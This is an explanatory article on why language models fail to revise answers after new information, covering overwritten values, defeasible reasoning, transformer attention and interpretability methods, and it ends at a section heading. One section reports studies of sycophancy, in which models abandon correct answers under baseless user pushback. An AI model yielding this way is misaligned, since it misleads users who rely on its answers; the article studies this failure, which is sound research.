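# How language models revise answers when given new information, and what interpretability studies show about why they fail

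## What revising an answer asks of a language model

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context is everything it reads before producing the next token, including the user's messages, any documents and its own earlier answers. Revision means changing an earlier answer because new information in the context makes it wrong or less likely to be right. Language models often fail to do this. For example, they repeat a delivery address that the customer has since replaced, or keep a conclusion after a later line in a log has removed the reason for it. Researchers study these failures by asking models questions and scoring the answers, and by measuring and altering the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The second approach is called interpretability.

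### Four kinds of new information

Take a short story. Ana keeps her spare key in a blue tin. Whenever she works late, her neighbour Ben lets himself in with it and feeds the cat. Tonight she is working late. A reader at this point would say that the key is in the tin and that Ben will feed the cat. Now add one of these sentences at the end:

- **A fact changes.** "This morning Ana moved the key to the desk drawer."
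- **The narrator corrects a statement.** "The tin was a mistake; the key has been in the desk drawer all along."
- **A new condition defeats a conclusion.** "Ben can only get in if someone has left the side gate open."
- **Evidence shifts the odds.** "At nine o'clock the cat is crying beside its bowl."

The first two both make "the drawer" the right answer to where the key is now, so a test needs a question about yesterday to tell them apart. The key was then in the tin in the first case and in the drawer in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reserves "revision" for new information about the same world and "updating" for news that the world has changed, but in the wider sense used for language models, revision covers both. In the entry's example, someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. She can rule out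 the magazine if she hears that the table holds a book, but not if she hears that somebody has since put a book there. One remedy the entry describes is to attach a time to every sentence, so that "tin, yesterday" and "drawer, today" no longer conflict.

A correction can also remove an answer without supplying a new one. In another of the entry's examples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a novel. The right answer about Cleopatra's children changes from "a son and a daughter" to "I don't know".

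For the third case, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, use a pair of examples from the psychology of reasoning. Both start with the premises that if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It follows that she will study late. Most people withdraw this conclusion when told "if the library stays open then she will study late", because the library's opening looks like a further requirement. They keep it when told "if she has some textbooks to read then she will study late", because the textbooks are just another reason to go. They read the first example as saying that she will study late if she has an essay and the library is open, and the second as saying that she will if she has an essay or textbooks to read. The two added sentences have the same grammar, so the reader needs general knowledge to tell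 them apart. In strict logic the conclusion follows in both examples, since the first two premises entail it whatever is added. The right answer here is the one people usually give, so Wilie and colleagues had several human annotators vote on what each added sentence does.

Philosophers divide such defeating information into two kinds, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits to John Pollock. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to believe the opposite of the conclusion, while undercutting defeaters only break the link between the reason and the conclusion. If we conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, learning that Tweety is a penguin rebuts that conclusion. The side gate in Ana's story is an undercutting defeater because it gives no reason to think that the cat will go hungry. The answer should flip after a rebutting defeater and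 usually become "can't tell" after an undercutting one, but a test that offers only "yes" and "no" can't record "can't tell".

The fourth case is about how much to revise. Say the odds that Ben feeds the cat tonight are 9 to 1, and the cat is three times as likely to cry at nine if he doesn't. If it cries, Bayes' rule divides the odds by three, to 3 to 1, so the probability that he fed it falls from 90% to 75%. The best single answer is still "yes", so a model that switches to "no" has revised too much, while one that stays 90% confident has revised too little. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), a test for robots that pool their reports, includes an example of revising too much. After weak counterevidence, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed its leading verdict to "anomalous" with probability 0.53, where the reference answer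 kept the earlier verdict. Some striking details should not change the odds at all. In an example from *MuSeToM* (2026), a test built on sensory cues, an almond-milk label lies near a pitcher that already has milk in it. The label doesn't show what is in the pitcher, but the model treated it as enough to change the belief.

### Pushback that carries no information

Now suppose the last line comes from the user and reads, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" This line adds no fact about the key or the cat, so the model should keep its answer.

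In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer questions, then gave them either a pressure message or a reference note with relevant evidence. They define unsupported yielding as changing a correct answer to a wrong one under pressure, and rational updating as changing a wrong answer to the correct one after receiving evidence. Averaged over four question sets, pressure overturned 70.5% of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, 49.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. Evidence corrected between 54% and 64% of wrong answers, depending on the model. The two Llama models therefore abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence.

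The pressure message behind the first set of figures was "I think the answer is" followed by a specific wrong answer, so it did give the model a candidate to repeat. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the answer the user names, and for short factual answers it attributes almost all of the effect to the named answer. Challenges that named no answer still turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but they did not lead to corrections of wrong answers.

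Whether a model should have changed its answer depends on the support it had at the time, not on whether the new answer was correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. Their results also show why a test has to include both well-supported and unsupported messages. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. A low rate of yielding to users is therefore weak evidence of sound judgment, since the model may seldom change its answer for anyone.

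### How a transformer reaches its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the terms that most interpretability work now uses. Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the vector for the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Any information that influences the answer must therefore reach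 that final vector.

Attention heads get it there. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and a head's job is to copy information from earlier positions into the current one. At the answer position the head computes a query vector $q$ from the residual stream. Every position $j$ that it can read from has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The head scores each position by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in those proportions:

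$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell}}, \qquad r = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query and key vectors, $a_j$ is the share of attention that goes to position $j$, and $r$ is the result that the head multiplies by one more matrix and adds to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies. Ordinary neural-network layers (MLPs) between the attention steps process each position separately.

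The weights sum to one, so more attention to one position means less for the others. Suppose that Ana has moved the key three times, and that an attention head gives the sentence with the current place a score of 2 and each of the three sentences with old places a score of 1. The current place has the largest single weight. But $e^2$ is about 7.4 and three times $e^1$ is about 8.2, so among these four sentences the old places together get 52% of the attention and the current one gets 48%. Each further move adds another old place and lowers the current place's share, even if its score stays the same. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) work this out for a one-layer transformer and use it to explain why models return superseded values.

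Old statements remain in the competition because nothing in this design removes them. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, and the vectors at each position depend only on that position and the ones before it. The sentence about the blue tin therefore has exactly the same keys and values after Ana moves the key as it had before. No later sentence can reach back and mark it as out of date. The news can only act further on, through the vectors at its own position and the positions after it. Elhage and colleagues do note that a layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream, and they saw hints of heads and neurons that do this. That happens within the vector at a single position, though, and leaves the tin sentence available for every later position to read. (Software around a model may trim or summarise a long conversation before the model sees it, which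 is a different matter.)

A transformer keeps something like a log of all the information it has been given, rather than overwriting old entries as a database does when an address changes. It therefore has to determine which entry applies each time it answers a question, but it can also use the log to answer questions about previous addresses.

### The steps of a correct revision

For the answer to come out as "the drawer", four things have to happen:

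1. **Register** the new information. The model's internal vectors have to carry the fact that Ana put the key in the drawer.
2. **Link** it to what it bears on. The drawer sentence has to count as being about the same key as the tin sentence, and the side gate as a condition on Ben's visit.
3. **Choose** between old and new. With both places available, the drawer has to win; with mere pushback, the old answer has to.
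4. **Carry** the choice into the answer, through whatever text and computation still lie between the choice and the reply.

A model need not perform these steps one after another, or in separate parts of the network, but they can fail separately, and the failures call for different repairs. *Legible Failures* (2026) mainly distinguishes between two reasons a model may answer wrongly. It may have no internal representation of the pairing that the question asks about, or it may have one and not use it. Supplying the information again is necessary in the first case but may not address the problem in the second.

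In MuSeToM's almond-milk example, the model fails to link correctly because it registers the label but attaches it to the wrong milk. In one example from the robot benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B seems to fail to choose. With the times removed from the reports, it gave two states a probability of 0.5 each and cited both the outdated report and the current one as support. Failures of the last step are easiest to see when a model writes out its reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of models attempting interactive CAPTCHAs, grades each failed attempt by how far the reasoning gets in correcting the wrong belief behind the failure. The levels, in order, are doubting the belief, working out the right alternative, giving the belief up, and ending with the correct view. Some attempts stop at the second level, where the model states the right alternative as its own conclusion, with support, but still holds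 the wrong belief at the end.

A model's written reasoning only partly reflects the computation that produces its answer, and in many experiments on revision, researchers ask for the answer alone. They then have to examine the model's internal vectors to tell which step failed.

### Tools for looking inside

**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations (the vectors it computes while running). The probe of Guo and colleagues takes the final-layer vector $h$ at the answer position and gives each of 21 candidate values a probability, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8%. Guo and colleagues also shuffled the labels to check that the probe was not just fitting noise, and the corresponding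 figures for the two models they tested were between 3.2% and 6.4%. A probe can show that information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. For that reason, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts probing on the lowest rung of its ladder of evidence, with other correlations.

**Patching.** To test for a cause, researchers intervene. In activation patching they replace one activation in a run of the model with its counterpart from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple case. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position copied in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference.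 For revision the two runs are a prompt on which the model fails and a matched prompt on which it succeeds. Guo and colleagues take the gap $g$ between the score of the current value and the score of the old one, and report how much of it a replacement restores:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

A value of 100 means full recovery, and a negative value means that the replacement favoured the old answer even more. A null result is harder to interpret. PatchLens takes it to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the model may instead have redundant routes to the same answer, or that the transplanted activation may not fit its new context. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list other names for the technique,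 including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

In ablation, researchers remove a component and observe what changes, to test whether the model needs it. They can set the component's output to zero or replace it with an average, random values or the output from an unrelated input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats these as variants of patching. If an error disappears when a head is removed, that head was contributing to the error. Researchers need to compare this result with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers, because almost any damage changes some answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts the evidence as strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and both effects hold on examples that were not used to find the component.

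**Steering** adds a chosen direction $v$ to an activation instead of copying or removing the activation. The researcher changes $h$ to $h + \alpha v$ and raises $\alpha$ until the output changes. This establishes that the direction can control the output, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the error. Guo and colleagues steered towards the current value at the last layer, using a direction built from the probe's weights, and they point out that this can favour the right answer directly without correcting the source of the error. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) finds that the literature also uses "activation patching" for ablations and for changes closer to steering, so it helps to check what an experiment did to the activation.

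**Sparse autoencoders.** The methods above start from something that the researcher has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidates instead. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few parts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out a common form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the code:

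$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The code can have many more entries than the activation, but TopK keeps only the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU turns any remaining negative number into zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the reconstruction error $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$ small. An older version leaves out TopK and adds a penalty to this loss instead:

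$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term grows with the total size of the entries in $z$, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a learned direction in the model's activation space called a feature, or latent. The entry measures how active that feature is on a given token.

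Training doesn't label features, so researchers collect texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask a language model what the first group has in common. They can then score the resulting label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. For example, a researcher might find a feature that is active on "if", "unless" and "provided that", and call it a conditional-reasoning detector. The label is based on a correlation between the feature and a kind of text, so it can be wrong about what the feature does. To learn whether the feature contributes to withdrawing the conclusion about Ben and the cat, the researcher would still have to ablate it or steer with it and see whether the answer changes.

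## Experiments with facts that are overwritten

The simplest test of revision gives one variable several values in a row and asks for the latest. Guo and colleagues use numbers as the values and add unrelated lines to control the length of the prompt. A prompt of this kind might read:

```
locker = 4417
pump = 82
locker = 9036
lamp = 15
locker = 2750
gate = 631
What is the current value of locker? Reply with the number only.
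```

The right answer is 2750. Answering 4417 or 9036 would be an old-value error, 82 would be a mix-up between variables, and a number that appears nowhere in the prompt would be an invention. Each line states a variable's name and value, so the model has little trouble working out which variable the new information updates. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the current value over the old ones.

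With two old values in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of 20-line prompts and 70% of 80-line prompts correctly. With eight old values, it answered 51% and 38% correctly. It was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without overwrites, so extra length reduced accuracy mainly when the prompt contained old values. Across all prompts with two, four or eight old values, the model made 333 errors. In 331 of them it gave an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it copied some other value from the prompt.

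Larger models can handle more old values before they start to make errors. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o got 7 of 50 prompts wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got 11 wrong. Every wrong answer was an old value.

Guo and colleagues tested whether a long run of updates confuses a model regardless of what the updates are about. They used conversations in which an identifier, such as the number of a pickup locker, changes 256 times. Qwen2.5-7B returned an old identifier in all 36 conversations. When the earlier updates concerned a different record, it answered all 36 correctly.

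### How accuracy falls as updates pile up

Psychologists have run similar tests on people for decades. Participants learn several words in turn for the same cue and then try to recall the latest. The earlier words make this harder, an effect called proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the test for language models. Their prompts contain a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", and each key receives between 3 and 400 values. Wang and Sun shuffle the updates so that the same key never appears twice in a row, then ask for the final value of every key.

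Accuracy fell in all the models tested, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per key, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered accuracy by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. At 400 updates, all but one of the mid-sized models had zero accuracy, while the largest models still did fairly well. When all the updates to one key came one after another, accuracy instead stayed close to perfect up to some threshold, then dropped abruptly to near zero.

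Wang and Sun also ran a version with the length fixed. All 46 keys received the same number of updates, and only the number of keys the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys, but its accuracy was below 5% with 46. This rules out length as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the old values, since a model that reports 46 keys also has more to look up and write. The locker conversations are better evidence of that effect because the question stays the same and only the target of the earlier updates changes.

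### Instructions to forget

People can partly overcome proactive interference when someone tells them to disregard the earlier items. Wang and Sun tested this in language models by inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, placed after most of the old values in the stream. At 100 updates per key, the instruction improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Wrong answers now clustered around the instruction, and models often picked a value from just before it. Asking the model to focus on what followed also did little, as did announcing a new session.

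Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake exchange: a question about the current values, a made-up reply from the assistant, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it had at 30 to 45 without it. The break seems to reduce the influence of everything before it, so it would be a poor fix for an assistant that also needs to remember older information, such as a user's previous address. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, instead trains a small network to reduce attention to superseded entries, but has only tried it on a model with 793,000 parameters.

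### Recalling the first value or the latest

Later items can also impair recall of an earlier one, which is called retroactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two kinds of interference by giving 39 models the same streams of updates and asking for either the first or the latest value in each of 46 categories. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on latest values.

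Chattaraj and Raj score each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A perfect score is about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, by 69.5 points on average. The effect size, which is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across models, was 1.73. In comparable tests, people usually do better on the latest values.

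The gap varies widely between models, though. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the way transformers attend to early tokens favours the first value. If so, the Claude result indicates that some other property of a model can almost cancel the effect.

The two studies disagree about whether bigger models resist proactive interference better. Wang and Sun found that they do, at least among open models, and that the length of the context window makes no significant difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained only 6% of the variation between the models they tested, which was not statistically significant. But they had to estimate the sizes of the proprietary models, and many of the models they tested use only some of their parameters on each token, so this is weak evidence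 that size doesn't matter.

Chattaraj and Raj also report that more than 97% of wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. This figure seems to count only explicit refusals as signs of uncertainty. A language model judge found refusals in 8.6% of the proactive errors that contained no value, and in none of the retroactive ones. But the model gave no value for the category in 42.5% of proactive errors, and a user would probably notice a missing entry. The 56.1% that gave an earlier value from the right category are more worrying because they look just like correct answers.

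### Changed preferences in conversation

Because lists of keys and values look little like a conversation, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory). Its core is 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes their preferences in music, meals or ways of learning. A program sets the values and their order, and GPT-4.1 wrote the text around them. Each dialogue contains one to six old values of the tested preference, along with updates to other preferences. Because the program sets every value, it can label a wrong answer as an old value, a value of another preference, or something else. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 dialogues and an old one in 589.

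One added message accounts for much of this. In half of the dialogues, shortly before the question, the user says they are still thinking about an old choice when comparing options. Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value in 85% of those dialogues and in 14.5% of the others. But the remark is ambiguous, since someone who is still thinking about the vegan menu may be reconsidering the change. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to say that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current, Qwen's old-value rate fell from 85% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 19% to zero.

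To test placement alone, they then took 600 pairs of dialogues with identical messages and moved the explicitly outdated mention from 20–32 messages before the question to 2–8 messages before it. Qwen2.5-7B's old-value rate rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never returned an old value in either position. In another 180 dialogues on a wider range of subjects, Qwen's rate rose from 21.7% to 27.8%, while Llama-3.1-8B's did not rise. Placing an old value near the question therefore makes some small models more likely to return it, but most of the 85% came from the ambiguous wording.

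Clarifying the question can backfire in the same way as an instruction to forget. Guo and colleagues added a statement to the question that later mentions of earlier choices are not updates. In the dialogues with the ambiguous remark, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 89% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 12% to 7%. The researchers suggest that mentioning "earlier choices" may make those choices more prominent for Qwen, but their test also changed other parts of the question.

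The answer format affects whether a test can detect these errors. On 783 changed-preference questions from ICF-Bench, a benchmark of whether models stop using outdated information, Qwen2.5-7B got 69% right when it wrote its own answer and 71% right when it picked from a list. But an old preference accounted for 82% of the wrong answers when the model wrote its own, and only 29% when it picked from a list. GPT-4o labelled most of the free-form answers, so the 82% is approximate, but the difference is too large for plausible labelling mistakes to explain. A multiple-choice test may therefore measure how often a model fails but give a misleading picture of which errors it makes.

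### Which old value comes back

The three studies differ on which old value a model returns. In the simple overwrite task, Guo and colleagues found a strong preference for the most recent one. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B returned the more recent in all 54 errors where it gave an old value. With eight, it returned the most recent in 44% of such errors, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and never returned the first. With 64, GPT-4o made seven errors and returned one of the two most recent old values each time.

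Chattaraj and Raj instead describe early values intruding on later ones. When each category had three values, the old values that models returned had an average position of 0.12, on a scale from 0 for the start of the sequence to 1 for the end. The average moved towards the middle as the number of values grew. They also report that models returned the first value in 14% of these errors. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.12 if both figures describe the three-value sequences, since each category then had only two old values.

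| | Variables | What the model reports | Old values it tends to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, simple task | One, among unrelated lines | One current value | The most recent ones |
| Wang and Sun | 46, with shuffled updates | All the current values | Recent ones under light load, with more from the start under heavy load |
| Chattaraj and Raj | 46, with first values followed by shuffled updates | All the first values or all the current ones | Early ones under light load, then nearer the middle |

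The number of variables can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun also used 46 and still found that the wrong answers under light load were values from just before the current one. The way the stream begins might also matter. Chattaraj and Raj's sequences appear to open with all 46 first values together, which could make them stand out as a list, whereas Wang and Sun mix first values in with the updates. The mix of models matters too, because the average model was 94% correct with three values per category, so a few weak models may account for many of the errors behind the 0.12. None of the three studies changes these features one at a time, so the disagreement is unresolved.

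### Reasoning before answering

Writing out some reasoning can help a model find the latest value before it answers. Guo and colleagues found that, with up to eight old values, asking Qwen2.5-7B for one sentence identifying the most recent assignment improved its accuracy, while letting it write a longer answer without asking for reasoning did not. With 256 old values, the same request barely helped, raising GPT-4o's score from 3 to 4 out of 36. Among models trained to reason at length, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34.

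The other two studies found little or no benefit from reasoning. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, and in three of the pairs the reasoning model did no better. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, o1 recalled first values almost perfectly but latest values very poorly. But both studies required models to give 46 values at once, and Wang and Sun's reasoning models ran out of output space at around 100 updates per key. GPT-5, which was perfect on the locker-style conversations, answered only 99 of Chattaraj and Raj's 188 latest-value questions correctly. Reasoning seems to solve the problem for a capable model only when it has to find one value rather than dozens.

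Guo and colleagues also built a task in which no line states the current value, so the model has to work it out. A log describes 16 warehouse slots, each holding one parcel, and 2,048 operations that each move parcels among two, three or four slots. Only committed operations in the production system count. The model has to name the parcel now in a given slot. As a check, the models also answered the same question from a snapshot of the final contents.

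GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 logs correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 of 40, and both got all 40 snapshots right. In nine of its failures, Claude reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens before answering, and 58% of the 31 answers it finished were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all its answers, so the limit doesn't explain its score. The model's approach also seems to matter, since all 31 of Claude's finished answers traced the one slot backwards through the log, while six of the nine unfinished ones had started to track all 16 slots forwards.

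The evidence that old values caused these failures is weaker than Guo and colleagues suggest. Claude's 13 wrong answers all named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier, but with 16 parcels circulating through 2,048 operations, almost any wrong answer would do the same. In one published example, Claude traced the parcel correctly through 210 moves and then misread one step. That looks like a slip in a long calculation, which could happen without interference from old values.

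In a variant with 1,024-line logs, some operations take effect only when a later line confirms them. This is closer to a later sentence changing what an earlier one means. Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly for 12 of 17 such logs, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect appeared on its own line, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on these logs. GPT-6 Astra was used in the work only to check the benchmark's labels. It read 50 of the more varied dialogues and gave the right value every time, but those dialogues are much easier than the logs.

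### From synthetic tasks to working systems

Guo and colleagues don't claim that their tasks show how often deployed systems make these mistakes, and their results on other tasks suggest that the rate depends heavily on the task. They examined errors on two existing benchmarks, BABILong, which hides facts in long texts, and Entity Tracking, which asks about boxes whose contents change. Only 1.4% of the errors on BABILong and 26% of those on Entity Tracking exactly matched an earlier state. They also had four recent reasoning models book venues and schedule sessions under constraints that kept changing. Each model made the best choice on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and all the failures were missing or unusable answers.

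The synthetic tasks are probably harder than everyday use in one way, because real users seldom change the same detail 256 times, but easier in another, because real users often signal a change indirectly, for example by mentioning their new commute. The models in the log experiments also had no tools, whereas an assistant that can run code could replay 2,048 operations exactly.

Deployed assistants often don't have access to the whole conversation. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about facts that change during long conversations. It got 92% right with the full text and 77% right when it had to rely on a limited memory that it maintained itself. An assistant with this kind of memory can fail to record an update, or delete it when editing its notes. It then no longer has the new value, so choosing more carefully between old and new values can't help.

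## Experiments with premises and evidence that should change a conclusion

In most overwriting tasks, the prompt contains the current value, so a model can answer correctly by copying it. Other experiments add a sentence that changes the conclusion the text supports, without stating the new one. The model then has to work out whether the added sentence affects the conclusion. In some of these experiments, the older information is still true and should still count, so the model also has to work out how much the conclusion should change.

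### The suppression task

Given the sentences "If it was raining, Alicia got wet" and "It was raining", nearly everyone concludes that Alicia got wet, an inference called modus ponens. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, discuss what happens when a third sentence is added: "If Alicia forgot her umbrella, Alicia got wet." Many people then no longer conclude that she got wet. The new sentence doesn't contradict the first two, but it brings to mind rainy days when Alicia had her umbrella and stayed dry, and readers can't tell whether this was one of them. If the third sentence is instead "If she fell into the pond, Alicia got wet", people still draw the conclusion, because the pond is just another way of getting wet.

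Byrne first reported this effect in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989), using the essay and library example. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports that 96% of the group that read only the two basic premises concluded that she would study late. So did 96% of the group that also read about textbooks, but only 38% of the group that also read about the library staying open. Later experiments found a weaker effect, and Cariani and Rips estimate that about half of people typically still draw the conclusion.

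The sentence about textbooks does affect a different inference, from the fact that she is studying late to the conclusion that she has an essay. This conclusion doesn't strictly follow, though people often draw it. When the textbooks were mentioned, only 13% did, according to *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023). Whether an added sentence matters therefore depends on which conclusion is being drawn.

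Researchers disagree about why people withhold the conclusion. Some think human reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove a conclusion the earlier premises supported. Cariani and Rips think people reason by ordinary logic, but that each new sentence can widen the situations they take an "if" to cover. At first, "if it was raining, Alicia got wet" covers typical rainy days and seems true. Once someone mentions an umbrella, it also has to cover days when she had one, and people stop accepting it.

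### Belief-R

Wilie and colleagues turned the suppression task into Belief-R, a test for language models. They took everyday causes and effects from ATOMIC, a public collection of commonsense knowledge, and had GPT-4 models write the premises. Five people then answered each question, and the researchers kept the questions on which at least four agreed, about 65%. This left 1,744 three-premise questions. In 1,074 "update" items, the added sentence should make the model answer "may or may not", and in 670 "maintain" items, the original conclusion should stand. The main score is the average of the accuracies on the two sets.

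Models with more than about six billion parameters usually did well on the two basic premises alone. The third premise caused trouble. These are the results for four of the larger models when they answered directly, next to the score for a rule that always keeps the original conclusion:

| | Update items | Maintain items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
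| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Always keep the conclusion | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The best average is barely above the 50% a model would get by ignoring the third premise. A model that applied strict logic would also get 50%, because it would keep every conclusion. That is a reasonable way to read the question, which is about what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises. Human annotators read the same wording and mostly answered "may or may not" on the update items, so the answer key reflects how people understand the question. But we can't tell from a low update score whether a model missed the connection between the two conditions or noticed it and applied a stricter standard.

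The results only loosely support the trade-off that Wilie and colleagues describe, in which models that do better on update items do worse on maintain items. Asking Mixtral to plan before answering raised both of its scores, to 44% and 53%, and asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step also raised both of its scores. Answers in the wrong format also counted as errors, which may have lowered both of Mixtral's scores. The results do show that a test needs both kinds of item, since GPT-4 Turbo would look excellent on the maintain items alone. Across the models, neither way of prompting for reasoning improved the average by much more than one percentage point.

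Each group in Byrne's experiment saw only one version of the argument, and the models in Belief-R read all three premises together in a fresh prompt, without their earlier answer. Neither test therefore requires anyone to change their mind. The models' failures can't come from commitment to an earlier answer, though that could explain why a model misses a late clue in a story. They come either from how the model links the new premise to the old ones or from the standard it applies after linking them. A sparse autoencoder feature that responds to "if" wouldn't distinguish these causes, since it could be equally active on the library and textbook sentences.

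### Newer tests of the same ability

The models in Belief-R date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. Newer tests mostly differ in how they establish the right answer. *DeltaLogic* (2026) takes problems from two logic benchmarks, FOLIO and ProofWriter, and makes one small edit to the premises. Logic alone determines how the edit affects the answer. For example, if people with a badge, and nobody else, may enter the lab, changing "Ana has a badge" to "Ana has no badge" should reverse the answer about Ana and leave the answer about Ben unchanged. A model can't lose marks here for being too strict. However, the test doesn't require everyday knowledge, such as how libraries work, which made the library example hard.

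*ArgGYM* (2026) also uses conclusions that new information can defeat, but a program generates the problems and computes the answers. It uses ASPIC+, a formal system in which arguments can attack one another. In the Tweety example, the conclusion that Tweety flies would hold again if a further argument defeated the claim that Tweety is a penguin. Because a program can check the answers, developers can also use the problems to train models by reward, as they do with mathematics and code. *ArgGYM* notes that tools for such training are much less developed for defeasible reasoning than for mathematics and code. Some of the weakness that Belief-R found may therefore come from too little training of this kind, although Belief-R does not test this.

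Other tests add information in stages or change what the model has to track. *DERELAB* (2026) combines defeasible reasoning with a test of confirmation bias, and notes that several earlier datasets could not add information in stages. *MuSeToM* tests whether a model can judge if another person should change a belief. GPT-4o made the milk-label mistake even when asked to reason step by step.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models revise what they infer from a speaker's remark when the speaker adds another. In one example, someone asks, "Do you need help with anything?" and hears, "I think C was looking for someone to do X." This suggests that they could help by doing X for C. If the speaker then adds that C has since found somebody, the model's probability for that suggestion should fall. In control items, the added remark either strengthens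 the suggestion, so the probability should rise, or has no bearing on it, so the probability should stay the same. A model that lowered its probability after every added remark would fail these controls. The items test the direction of a change but not its size, because measuring size requires a problem with a known correct amount.

### How much evidence stands behind a prediction

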